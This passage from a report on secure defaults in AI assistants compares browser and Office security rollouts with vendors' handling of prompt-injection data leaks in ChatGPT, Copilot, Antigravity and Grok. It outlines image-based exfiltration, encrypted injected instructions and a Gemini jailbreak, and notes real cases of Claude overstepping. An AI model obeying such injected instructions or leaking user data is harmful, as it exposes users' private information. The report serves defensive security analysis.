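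These posts show that breakage happens, but not how often, and some of the failures may be ordinary bugs. In *View CSPs not sourced anymore for apps published in store*, a developer traced blank ChatGPT apps, including a holiday cottage search tool, to ChatGPT switching from one of two app descriptions to the other. ChatGPT then wrongly left the apps' own domains out of the CSP, and the browser blocked their scripts, as that policy required.

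### Warnings and exceptions

OpenAI cites warning fatigue as a reason not to rely on a list of trusted sites. People visit many sites besides the most popular ones, so a strict list would often interrupt them for no good reason. OpenAI worries that such friction "can train people to click through prompts without thinking".

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work in a test environment. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

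This result is much better evidence than the overall approval rate, which Anthropic now puts at 97%, because the result counts only approvals of something harmful. It supports OpenAI's claim that repeated prompts wear people down. But even early in a session, about five in six testers approved the dangerous command, so fatigue can't fully explain the approvals. The testers also had no projects of their own at stake, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing these prompts with a classifier. People may pay more attention to an occasional warning about a link.

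Users also turn prompts off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts bypassed altogether. The strict default protected these users much less than it appeared to.

OpenAI's link check still causes friction. In *Verifying URLs used in apps*, a developer complained that ChatGPT warned users about links to the developer's own website, but not about links in the Booking.com and Uber apps. The solution was to declare the website in the app's settings and submit a new version of the app. This spares users the repeated warning, but the developer has to do it again whenever the site's domain changes.

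Such declarations are easy to get wrong. The developer in *MCP Apps open standard migration* had to list the same domain twice, once in the open standard's format and once in OpenAI's. In *Trouble with CSP after publishing dev app*, an app's files loaded during development but not after publication. Somebody also has to configure a sandbox for each new capability, which is why Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxes "safe but high-maintenance".

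A vendor may also recommend turning off a protection that malfunctions. When some custom GPTs got stuck waiting for users to confirm an action, OpenAI posted a notice suggesting "Always allow" as an immediate fix. Users who did this would have had to remember to change the setting back.

### Chrome's cookie change

Browser makers have dealt with these problems for longer. In 2020, Google changed Chrome to withhold cookies with no SameSite setting from most requests started by other websites. This made cross-site request forgery harder, but it could break logins that pass through another company's site, services spread over several domains, and content embedded in other sites' pages. Developers could keep a cookie working in these cases by labelling it "SameSite=None" and "Secure" and sending it over an encrypted connection.

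Chromium's *SameSite Updates* records the rollout:

| Date | What Google did |
|---|---|
| Early October 2019 | Turned on the new default for half the users of two early test versions |
| 31 October 2019 | Extended the test to half the users of Chrome 79 Beta |
| 4 February 2020 | Released Chrome 80 with the new default still off |
| Week of 17 February 2020 | Turned it on for a small share of ordinary users |
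| 2 and 9 March 2020 | Increased that share |
| 3 April 2020 | Turned it off again for ordinary users |
| 14 July 2020 | Resumed the rollout |
| 11 August 2020 | Raised the target to all users of Chrome 80 and later |

Google paused its SameSite cookie changes because of COVID-19, to keep websites that provided essential services stable (Chromium Blog, *Resuming SameSite Cookie Changes in July*, 2020). By then it had tested the change for six months and, according to Chromium Blog's *Temporarily rolling back SameSite Cookie Changes*, had contacted individual websites to help them prepare. It evidently still thought that some important sites might break.

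Google also kept an exception for logins that submit a form from another site. Chrome continued to send an unlabelled cookie with such forms for the cookie's first two minutes. In 2019, the Chromium project planned to remove this exception sometime after Chrome 80, but Chrome still has it. A forged form can therefore still use a fresh, unlabelled login cookie.

Companies got a separate exception that let their administrators restore the old behaviour for chosen domains or for all of them, and Google promised to keep this option until at least 14 July 2021. After feedback from users and business customers, Google had also delayed the beta test by one version so that administrators could try these controls first.

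### Macros in Office

Microsoft had a harder time with macros, small programs stored inside Office documents. Criminals have used them to spread malware since the 1990s. When a user opened a document from the internet, Office used to show a warning with an "Enable Content" button that let the user run the macro with one click. Companies could block these macros by policy, but most of the protection depended on somebody choosing to block them.

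In February 2022, Microsoft announced that Office for Windows would block macros from the internet by default. The new warning has no button to enable them, so a user who needs a macro has to open the file's properties and select "Unblock", which is harder to do by reflex. Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* gives 12 April as the date of the first release, which went to users of a preview version.

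Microsoft then withdrew the change from Current Channel, Office's main release channel. According to Office Watch, a customer asked about it on 6 July in the comments below the original announcement, and nine minutes later a Microsoft employee confirmed that the company had begun reversing the change before notifying anyone. Microsoft notified administrators on 7 July, giving "feedback" as its only reason in the notice, which is reproduced in AskWoody's *Dear Microsoft dont give up on this please*. Duo's *Microsoft Rolls Back Strategy to Block Office Macros By Default* reports that Microsoft later said it would make changes "to enhance usability" and was still committed to the new default.

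Microsoft restored the block to the main channel on 27 July, three weeks after the customer's question. Businesses on slower release channels received it in October 2022 or January 2023. Microsoft extended it to Publisher in February 2023 and to Project in August 2024. The pause was short compared with the time Microsoft took to block these macros by default, which Sophos' *Office macro security* calculates was closer to 25 years than 20.

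Microsoft didn't specify which complaints led to the pause. Its instructions for administrators indicate what could break, including files on an office network, files downloaded from SharePoint, templates and add-ins. An administrator can unblock these by trusting a folder, a website or the publisher who signed the macro. But trusting a website gives it extra permissions outside Office, and anyone who can save a file in a trusted folder can get a macro past the block. Office also continued to run macros in files where the user had already enabled them. This kept old documents working but left users unprotected from any malicious macros in them.

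### Why CSP spread slowly

Google and Microsoft could each change a default in their own software, but each website has to write its own Content Security Policy (CSP), and a mistake breaks that website. Adoption has been slow. *Security*, a chapter of HTTP Archive's 2025 review of the web, found a CSP on 21.9% of sites, up from 18.5% a year earlier. Report URI's *10 years of watching the web* found one on 20.8% of the leading sites that responded on 13 June 2026 (170,057 of 819,002). The two surveys cover different sites, so the lower figure doesn't mean that adoption fell. In Report URI's data, the number of sites with a CSP has more than doubled since 2022.

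Many of these policies don't limit where a page can load content from. HTTP Archive found that sites most often use CSP to require encrypted connections or to stop other sites from displaying their pages in a frame. Of the policies with rules about scripts, 92% included "unsafe-inline", an option that normally lets the browser run any code written directly into the page. Report URI found the option in 46.8% of policies, a lower figure at least partly because it includes policies with no rules about scripts.

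*CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (2016), by Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues at Google, tested 26,011 different content security policies from about 1.7 million hosts. Under 94.72% of them, an attacker who had found a way to insert code into a page could still run it. Most failed immediately because they allowed inline code or scripts from any site. Of the 9.37% that were stricter, at least half still failed, some of them because a permitted domain offered a script that an outsider could control. Fourteen of the fifteen domains that sites most often allowed for scripts offered one.

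Weichselbaum and colleagues concluded that maintaining a safe list of domains for a complex application was "infeasible in practice". They recommended marking each approved script with a random value that the attacker can't guess. Their figures are ten years old and cover scripts, not how well a chat product's CSP blocks images. But the CSPs in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Superhuman failed for much the same reason as the stricter policies.

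Sites allow inline code because their own pages often contain it. Report URI explains that to stop allowing it, a site must find every such script, including those added by other companies, and warns, "Guess wrong and you break the site". Sites can test a policy first in CSP's report-only mode, in which the browser reports what the policy would block but doesn't block it. Report URI sells a service that collects these reports, so it has an interest in recommending them, but Weichselbaum and colleagues describe the same mode.

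Report URI also found that protections spread quickly when infrastructure companies turned them on for their customers. For example, 44% of the responding sites now support encryption designed to resist quantum computers, because Cloudflare and Google enabled it by default. This example somewhat overstates how easily companies can turn on protections by default. Cloudflare could turn on the new encryption for everyone because browsers without it can use the older kind, whereas a strict CSP would have broken many of the same websites.

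In December 2025, veganmosfet reported in *Data Exfiltration via Image Rendering in RAG Chatbot Frontend* that dify, an open-source platform for building chat products, applied no content security policy (CSP) to images in chats by default. A strict policy would have broken any customer's chatbot that displayed images from other sites, but without one, every customer had to know that loading images could leak data in order to guard against it.

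### Would the same methods work for assistants?

Staged rollout works at least as well for an assistant as for a browser, because the vendor runs the service and can turn a restriction on for some accounts before others. Anthropic did this with Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier, rather than the user, reviews actions. It released a preview to Team customers on 24 March 2026, made the mode available to everyone on 10 July, and made it the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August. Anthropic left it off for Enterprise and API customers at first so that administrators could review it, and didn't override a default that someone had pinned. Auto mode removes an annoyance as well as adding a check, so customers might react differently to a change that only takes something away.

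Advance warning is harder to give. Google gave websites months to label their cookies and let developers turn on the new behaviour early to test it. ChatGPT developers had less chance to prepare. The holiday-cottage app worked in Developer Mode but failed once published, so testing in Developer Mode would have missed the problem. OpenAI also had a reason to be discreet, since a detailed notice about a leak it hadn't yet closed could have helped attackers. But it could have told developers that images from actions would stop displaying and left out how the leak worked. Microsoft announced its macro block two months before the first release, even though criminals were already using macros.

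Temporary exceptions are riskier in an assistant than in a browser. An attacker can exploit Chrome's exception only for two minutes after a site sets a cookie. If OpenAI exempted older connectors from a new restriction, an attacker could target their users for as long as the exemption lasted. A narrower exemption, such as letting one app show images from one domain, would be safer, provided that outsiders can't use that domain to collect data. The Chrome case suggests giving exceptions a fixed end date, because developers come to depend on them.

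Breakage reports could work very well for OpenAI, whose software already checks each address and tool call. OpenAI could apply a new rule in report-only mode and count what it would have blocked in each app, but wouldn't know which blocked images mattered to users. The developer would know, but requests that OpenAI blocks never reach the developer's server. OpenAI would therefore have to send developers a report of each blocked request, as browsers can do for CSP.

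Anthropic accepted a weaker defence in auto mode in exchange for fewer interruptions. In its published measurements, the mode's fast first filter blocked 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's staff. A slower second check of the flagged actions reduced this to 0.4%, but it also let through more actions that should have been stopped. The share missed rose from 1.8% to 5.7% in 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data, and from 6.6% to 17% in 52 real cases where Claude had overstepped.

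Unlike a website, an assistant can also recover from a mistaken block. When auto mode refuses an action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code asks the user. Retrying makes false alarms less disruptive, but it also gives a hijacked model several attempts to find an action the classifier will allow.

No AI vendor appears to have published how many sessions or integrations a new default broke. Neither OpenAI's *Plugin UI changelog*, which lists changes to app permissions, nor its notice about the stuck custom GPTs includes such a figure. The closest published figure comes from Gusto, a payroll company, where about 10% of Claude Code sessions since mid-May included a refusal by auto mode. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks",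 but the figure doesn't distinguish correct refusals from false alarms. If each harmless action has an independent 0.4% chance of being blocked, a session with 26 of them has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm, so mistakes alone could produce a figure like Gusto's.

In their accounts of their rollouts, Google and Microsoft don't report how many websites or documents broke either. The lack of figures matters more for assistants, because vendors cite compatibility problems as a reason to leave strict protections off. OpenAI may be right that a strict allow-list would produce too many false alarms for most people, but outsiders can't check this without knowing how many requests such a list would block.

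## Who decides that an unsafe default must change?

The vendor usually decides, often only after a researcher reports a leak. Its security staff first judge whether the report describes a vulnerability. If it does, the company presses its engineers to fix it. Google, for example, monitors a product team's progress on a vulnerability and escalates it if necessary. A report that doesn't qualify may still reach the engineers, but nobody has to act on it.

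### What counts as a vulnerability?

Microsoft (2023) added AI flaws to its severity ratings so that its engineers and outside researchers could judge them by the same criteria. It rates a prompt injection "Critical" if the attacker can steal another user's data or act in that user's name without the victim clicking anything, and "Important" if the victim has to click. Microsoft treats these ratings as guidelines and also considers how easy the attack is. For instance, it rated SearchLeak critical even though the victim had to open a link.

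Because Microsoft requires a security impact, an injection that only makes the assistant give Ruth the wrong delivery date might not qualify, even if she loses a day's baking.

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined how 264 AI vendors handle reports of flaws. They found no way to report a flaw at 36% of the vendors. Another 40% paid bug bounties, which are rewards for valid reports. Only 18% mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Only 14 policies addressed prompt injection, of which ten accepted reports of it and four excluded them.

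Vendors were more willing to accept an AI flaw when their policies defined it by the harm it did to the system, such as one customer gaining access to another's data. They accepted 91% of such flaws. A researcher is therefore better off reporting that a stranger can read a customer's invoices than reporting a prompt injection.

Vendors most often excluded AI flaws because they saw no demonstrable harm (eight vendors) or considered the behaviour normal for a model (seven). Four cited low risk, including GitHub, which called its choice "a security/usability trade-off". A vendor's policy doesn't always determine what it fixes. Cursor's policy, for example, doesn't mention AI flaws, but the company has patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code.

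Bounty programmes also exclude problems the company already knows about. Google (2023) applied this rule to its AI products. The rule prevents a company from paying many people for the same discovery, but it means a researcher earns nothing for showing that a known leak is still open.

### OpenAI's "won't fix"

Johann Rehberger reported ChatGPT's image leak to OpenAI on 9 April 2023. According to Embrace The Red's *Advanced Data Exfiltration Techniques with ChatGPT*, OpenAI classified the leak as "won't fix".

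OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a reason for that decision. Piao and colleagues quote OpenAI's general position that model security issues don't suit bug bounties because they are not "standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". That argument is fair for prompt injection but not for the image leak, which a vendor can stop in the chat page without changing the model. Microsoft and Anthropic had done so in their main chatbots by the end of July 2023. Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Fixes Data Exfiltration Vulnerability in Azure AI Playground* describes a similar fix that September in a Microsoft tool for trying out models.

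On 12 December 2023, Rehberger published a demonstration of a custom GPT that asked users for their email address and password and sent both to his server. SecurityWeek's *Malicious GPT Can Phish Credentials, Exfiltrate Them to External Server* reports that OpenAI began introducing protections afterwards. The publicity may have prompted the change, but OpenAI had also begun letting customers build custom GPTs in November, which made the leak more dangerous.

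OpenAI's later handling of such reports was uneven. In October 2024, Rehberger reported several ways around its new link check. In Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*, he says he asked repeatedly about a fix in the month before publication and got no update.

PromptArmor found a similar image leak in the logs that OpenAI provides to developers. A developer could block images in her own product and still leak data when she opened the log of a conversation. PromptArmor followed up four times before OpenAI closed the report as "Not applicable".

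### Google's known issues

Google released its code editor Antigravity on 18 November 2025. Within days, a researcher reported that its agent could leak data through images, and Google classified this as "intended behavior" (Willison, 2025).

Google also published a list of known issues, including data leaks and the running of hostile commands. It admitted that although the agent was cautious about opening sensitive files, "there's no enforcement". It also said it was working on fixes, which is hard to reconcile with calling the behaviour intended.

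Some of these flaws are older than Antigravity, which is based on Windsurf, a code editor whose code Google had licensed for about $2.4 billion. According to Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, Rehberger had reported several of the same problems to Windsurf in May 2025. He guesses that Antigravity's release surprised Google's security team.

A list of known issues can also lead a vendor to dismiss a new one. *Forced Descent* (2025), by the security company Mindgard, describes how a hostile coding project could plant a command that ran every time Antigravity started, even after a reinstall. Mindgard reported this to Google on 19 November. Two days later, Google closed the report as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)" and said it already knew about the problem.

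Mindgard objected that neither item on the list described its attack. In the list, Google also invited reports of commands that ran when automatic execution was off, and Mindgard's attack worked with it off. Google reopened the report the same day. On 25 November, it broadened the list's wording on data leaks without telling Mindgard, and Mindgard published its findings. Later that day, Google told Mindgard it had passed the report to the product team, which would decide whether a fix was necessary.

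The image leak remained open much longer. *Faking the Pipeline* (Odson and Morris, 2026), dated 17 June 2026, describes using an image to get a password-like key out of Antigravity seven months after the product's release. Antigravity asked for the user's approval first, but described the action as creating a "visual debug token" and didn't show where the data would go.

Google treated another Antigravity flaw differently. Pillar Security found a way around Secure Mode, a stricter setting, and reported it on 6 January 2026. According to CyberScoop, Google patched the flaw on 28 February and paid a bounty.

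The flaws differed in severity, but what Google had promised probably also affected its response. Secure Mode was supposed to prevent the attack, so its failure was clearly a bug. Google had promised no enforcement in the default setting, so it could call the leak intended behavior. Under rules like these, fewer flaws count as vulnerabilities when a vendor promises less, and users who keep the default settings have the weakest claim to a fix.

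### Two replies to Checkmarx

In October 2025, the security company Checkmarx reported one leak to Google and a different one to Microsoft. Neither company agreed to fix the leak reported to it. Their replies appear in Checkmarx's *Exploiting Markdown Injection in AI agents*.

The report to Google concerned links in Gemini's replies, which can still leak private data when the user clicks one. Google closed the report after four days as "Won't Fix (Infeasible)". In its written reply, Google gave a different reason, that the risk was too small to track as a security bug. It explained that its bounty programme covers flaws that "substantially affect the confidentiality or integrity of user data".

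A complete fix would require Gemini to remove links that people want when they search the web. A partial fix is possible, since OpenAI's Safe Url check warns users before they open an unverified link. Checkmarx accepted that Google could decline to fix the problem, but argued that Google should then warn users about the risk.

The report to Microsoft described how Checkmarx had used an image in Copilot Chat to leak a key from a programmer's computer. Microsoft took 20 days to decide that this was not a vulnerability. It said the attack was unreliable, triggered warnings and needed several user actions that were not part of the default setup. Microsoft also assumes that people at work review and trust the code they choose to run. It shared the report with its engineers, who were to look for ways to make the behaviour clearer to users.

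Checkmarx called this a zero-click leak because the image loaded as soon as the reply appeared, while Microsoft counted the steps the user had to take before that. The difference matters because Microsoft rates zero-click data theft as critical but gave this report no rating. Microsoft's point about trusted code is also less convincing here, since Checkmarx says the hostile instructions could come from an online article.

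### xAI and Grok

xAI has twice left a reported leak open in its chatbot Grok. The first was an image leak in the iPhone app for the social network X. Rehberger, in *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, says that xAI at first couldn't reproduce it. After weeks of questions, it closed all his reports as "Informational" and said this one had no practical impact, although three volunteers had let him confirm that the leak exposed their data.

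A day or two after he published, xAI stopped Grok from putting the user's name and chat history into the first image address. The app still loaded images from any server, and so did a separate Grok app that xAI released in January 2025.

Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026) disclosed the second leak. Grok could leak a user's chat history when she asked it to summarise a hostile web page, even if she didn't click on anything. The page's instructions were encrypted, so a filter couldn't read them, but Grok could decrypt them with its code tool.

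Adversa, another security company, reported the attack to xAI on 3 June 2026. xAI acknowledged the report but gave Adversa no date for a fix and no reason for the delay, and it didn't answer further messages on 4 and 10 August. The attack still worked on 19 August, eleven weeks after the report. Adversa published its findings the next day but withheld the attack text. On 25 August, Arntz (2026) wrote in *Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more* that xAI had taken no action.

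### How long do fixes take?

The table covers flaws for which both dates are public.

| Flaw | Reported | Fixed | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, image leak | 9 April 2023 | December 2023, partly | 8 months |
| Bing Chat, image leak | April 2023 | By 15 June 2023 | 2 months |
| Claude, image leak | 12 July 2023 | Late July 2023 | 2 weeks |
| Azure AI Playground, image leak | 24 July 2023 | 13 September 2023 | 7 weeks |
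| Microsoft 365 Copilot, EchoLeak | January 2025 | May 2025 | 4 to 5 months |
| ChatGPT, prompts in links | 15 April 2025 | 11 July 2025 | 3 months |
| ChatGPT Deep Research, ShadowLeak | 18 June 2025 | By early August 2025 | 7 weeks |
| Copilot Personal, Reprompt | August 2025 | January 2026 | 5 months |
| Copilot Personal, CoSnitch | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 | 8 months |
| Antigravity, Secure Mode | 6 January 2026 | 28 February 2026 | 8 weeks |
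| Microsoft 365 Copilot, ReLeak (three leaks) | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 17 September to 15 November 2026 | 1 to 3½ months |

These cases are not a random sample, so they can't be used to rank the vendors. Microsoft appears most often, but that may be because researchers study its products more or because it confirms more of its fixes. Unpublished reports and leaks that vendors found and fixed themselves are missing.

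The table also leaves out the worst outcomes, flaws that nobody has fixed, because they have no fix date. These include the second Grok leak and the one in Atlassian's Rovo. The fix dates aren't fully comparable either, because some come from the vendor and nobody outside the company checked them.

### Researchers and business customers

Publication is the strongest pressure a researcher can apply. OpenAI, xAI and Google each declined to fix a leak, then acted within days of an article about it. However, attackers can also learn from publication where to look, and it doesn't always work, as the second Grok case shows.

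Researchers have less influence over problems they don't report. Adversa used the same encryption trick to make Gemini produce content it normally refuses to write. Adversa didn't tell Google, because Google's disclosure programme excludes bypasses of a model's safety rules. Gemini became much more resistant over the summer anyway, though Adversa couldn't tell why.

More than one company may also be responsible for a flaw. Piao and colleagues note that many products run on another firm's model, so a researcher may not know which firm to tell. They recommend that the company selling the product either forward reports of flaws to its supplier or name the supplier.

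Business customers can make security a condition of buying. Adversa advises them to ask whether a product keeps a tool's output separate from instructions and can refuse actions based on outside text. But these customers also dislike disruption, and Google delayed its cookie change partly because of their feedback. A vendor can satisfy both demands with an optional setting for administrators, as OpenAI did when it offered Lockdown Mode to organisations first.

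### OWASP, NCSC and CISA

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free security advice, keeps a list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. Prompt injection is first in the 2025 edition. OWASP can't make a vendor change anything, but its list affects how people report flaws. Piao and colleagues found that the bounty platforms HackerOne and Bugcrowd had added the list's categories to their reporting forms. A researcher can therefore file a prompt injection report with a vendor whose policy never mentions AI, although the vendor may still reject it.

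In November 2023, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Guidelines for secure AI system development* with partners in other countries. The guidelines say that the most secure setting should ideally be the only one, and that where users need a choice, the default should protect them against common threats.

In its general *Secure by Design* guidance, also from 2023, CISA asks software makers to turn on important protections at no extra charge. It suggests replacing "hardening guides", which tell customers how to make a product safer, with "loosening guides", which explain the risks of making it less safe. Lockdown Mode takes the opposite approach, because the user has to find the safer setting. OpenAI's Elevated Risk labels are closer to what CISA recommends.

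All this advice is voluntary. David C warns that nobody may ever fully fix prompt injection. He meant this as a reason to limit what a model can do when an injection succeeds, but a vendor could use it as an excuse to list prompt injection as a known risk.

### What does the EU Cyber Resilience Act require?

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in October 2024, makes secure defaults a legal duty. It covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network and that a company supplies commercially in the EU, even if the product is free. Annex I requires these products to have "a secure by default configuration" and a way for users to restore it. A manufacturer and a business customer can agree to different terms only for a product made specially for that customer.

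The same annex bans the sale of products with known exploitable vulnerabilities. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, with no exception for behaviour that the vendor intended. A public list of known data leaks could therefore cause legal difficulties for a company like Google. Nobody yet knows how regulators will apply the ban to prompt injection, which no vendor can rule out.

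Manufacturers apply these requirements based on their own risk assessment, and the Act doesn't say which settings a chat assistant needs. Most manufacturers may also assess their own compliance, although regulators can check it later. The Act classes web browsers as "important" products, so the maker of a browser such as Atlas may assess its own compliance only if it follows approved standards. Otherwise, an outside body must do the assessment.

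The duty on defaults applies from 11 December 2027. Products on the market by then are exempt unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them. A company that breaks the Annex I requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

An earlier duty, which starts on 11 September 2026, requires manufacturers to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their products, including older ones. But it wouldn't have applied to most of the leaks in the table, because researchers demonstrated them with permission and the vendors knew of no real attacks.

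The Act covers cloud services only in part. A manufacturer's servers count as part of its product if the manufacturer is responsible for their software and the product needs them for one of its functions. A ChatGPT app on a phone can't answer without OpenAI's servers, so the Act seems to cover both the app and the servers. A chat service that people use only through a website is probably outside the Act, because the user gets no software product that depends on the provider's servers. NIS2, another set of EU rules on network security, applies to many cloud providers, but it governs how a company manages risk and doesn't require secure defaults in each product.

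The law may therefore protect Ruth when she uses an assistant's app but not when she uses the same assistant in her browser. But a fix on the vendor's servers, such as a limit on which pages the assistant can fetch, would protect her in both places. The Act might not require the vendor to have a CSP for the chat website, because the CSP would not be part of the app.
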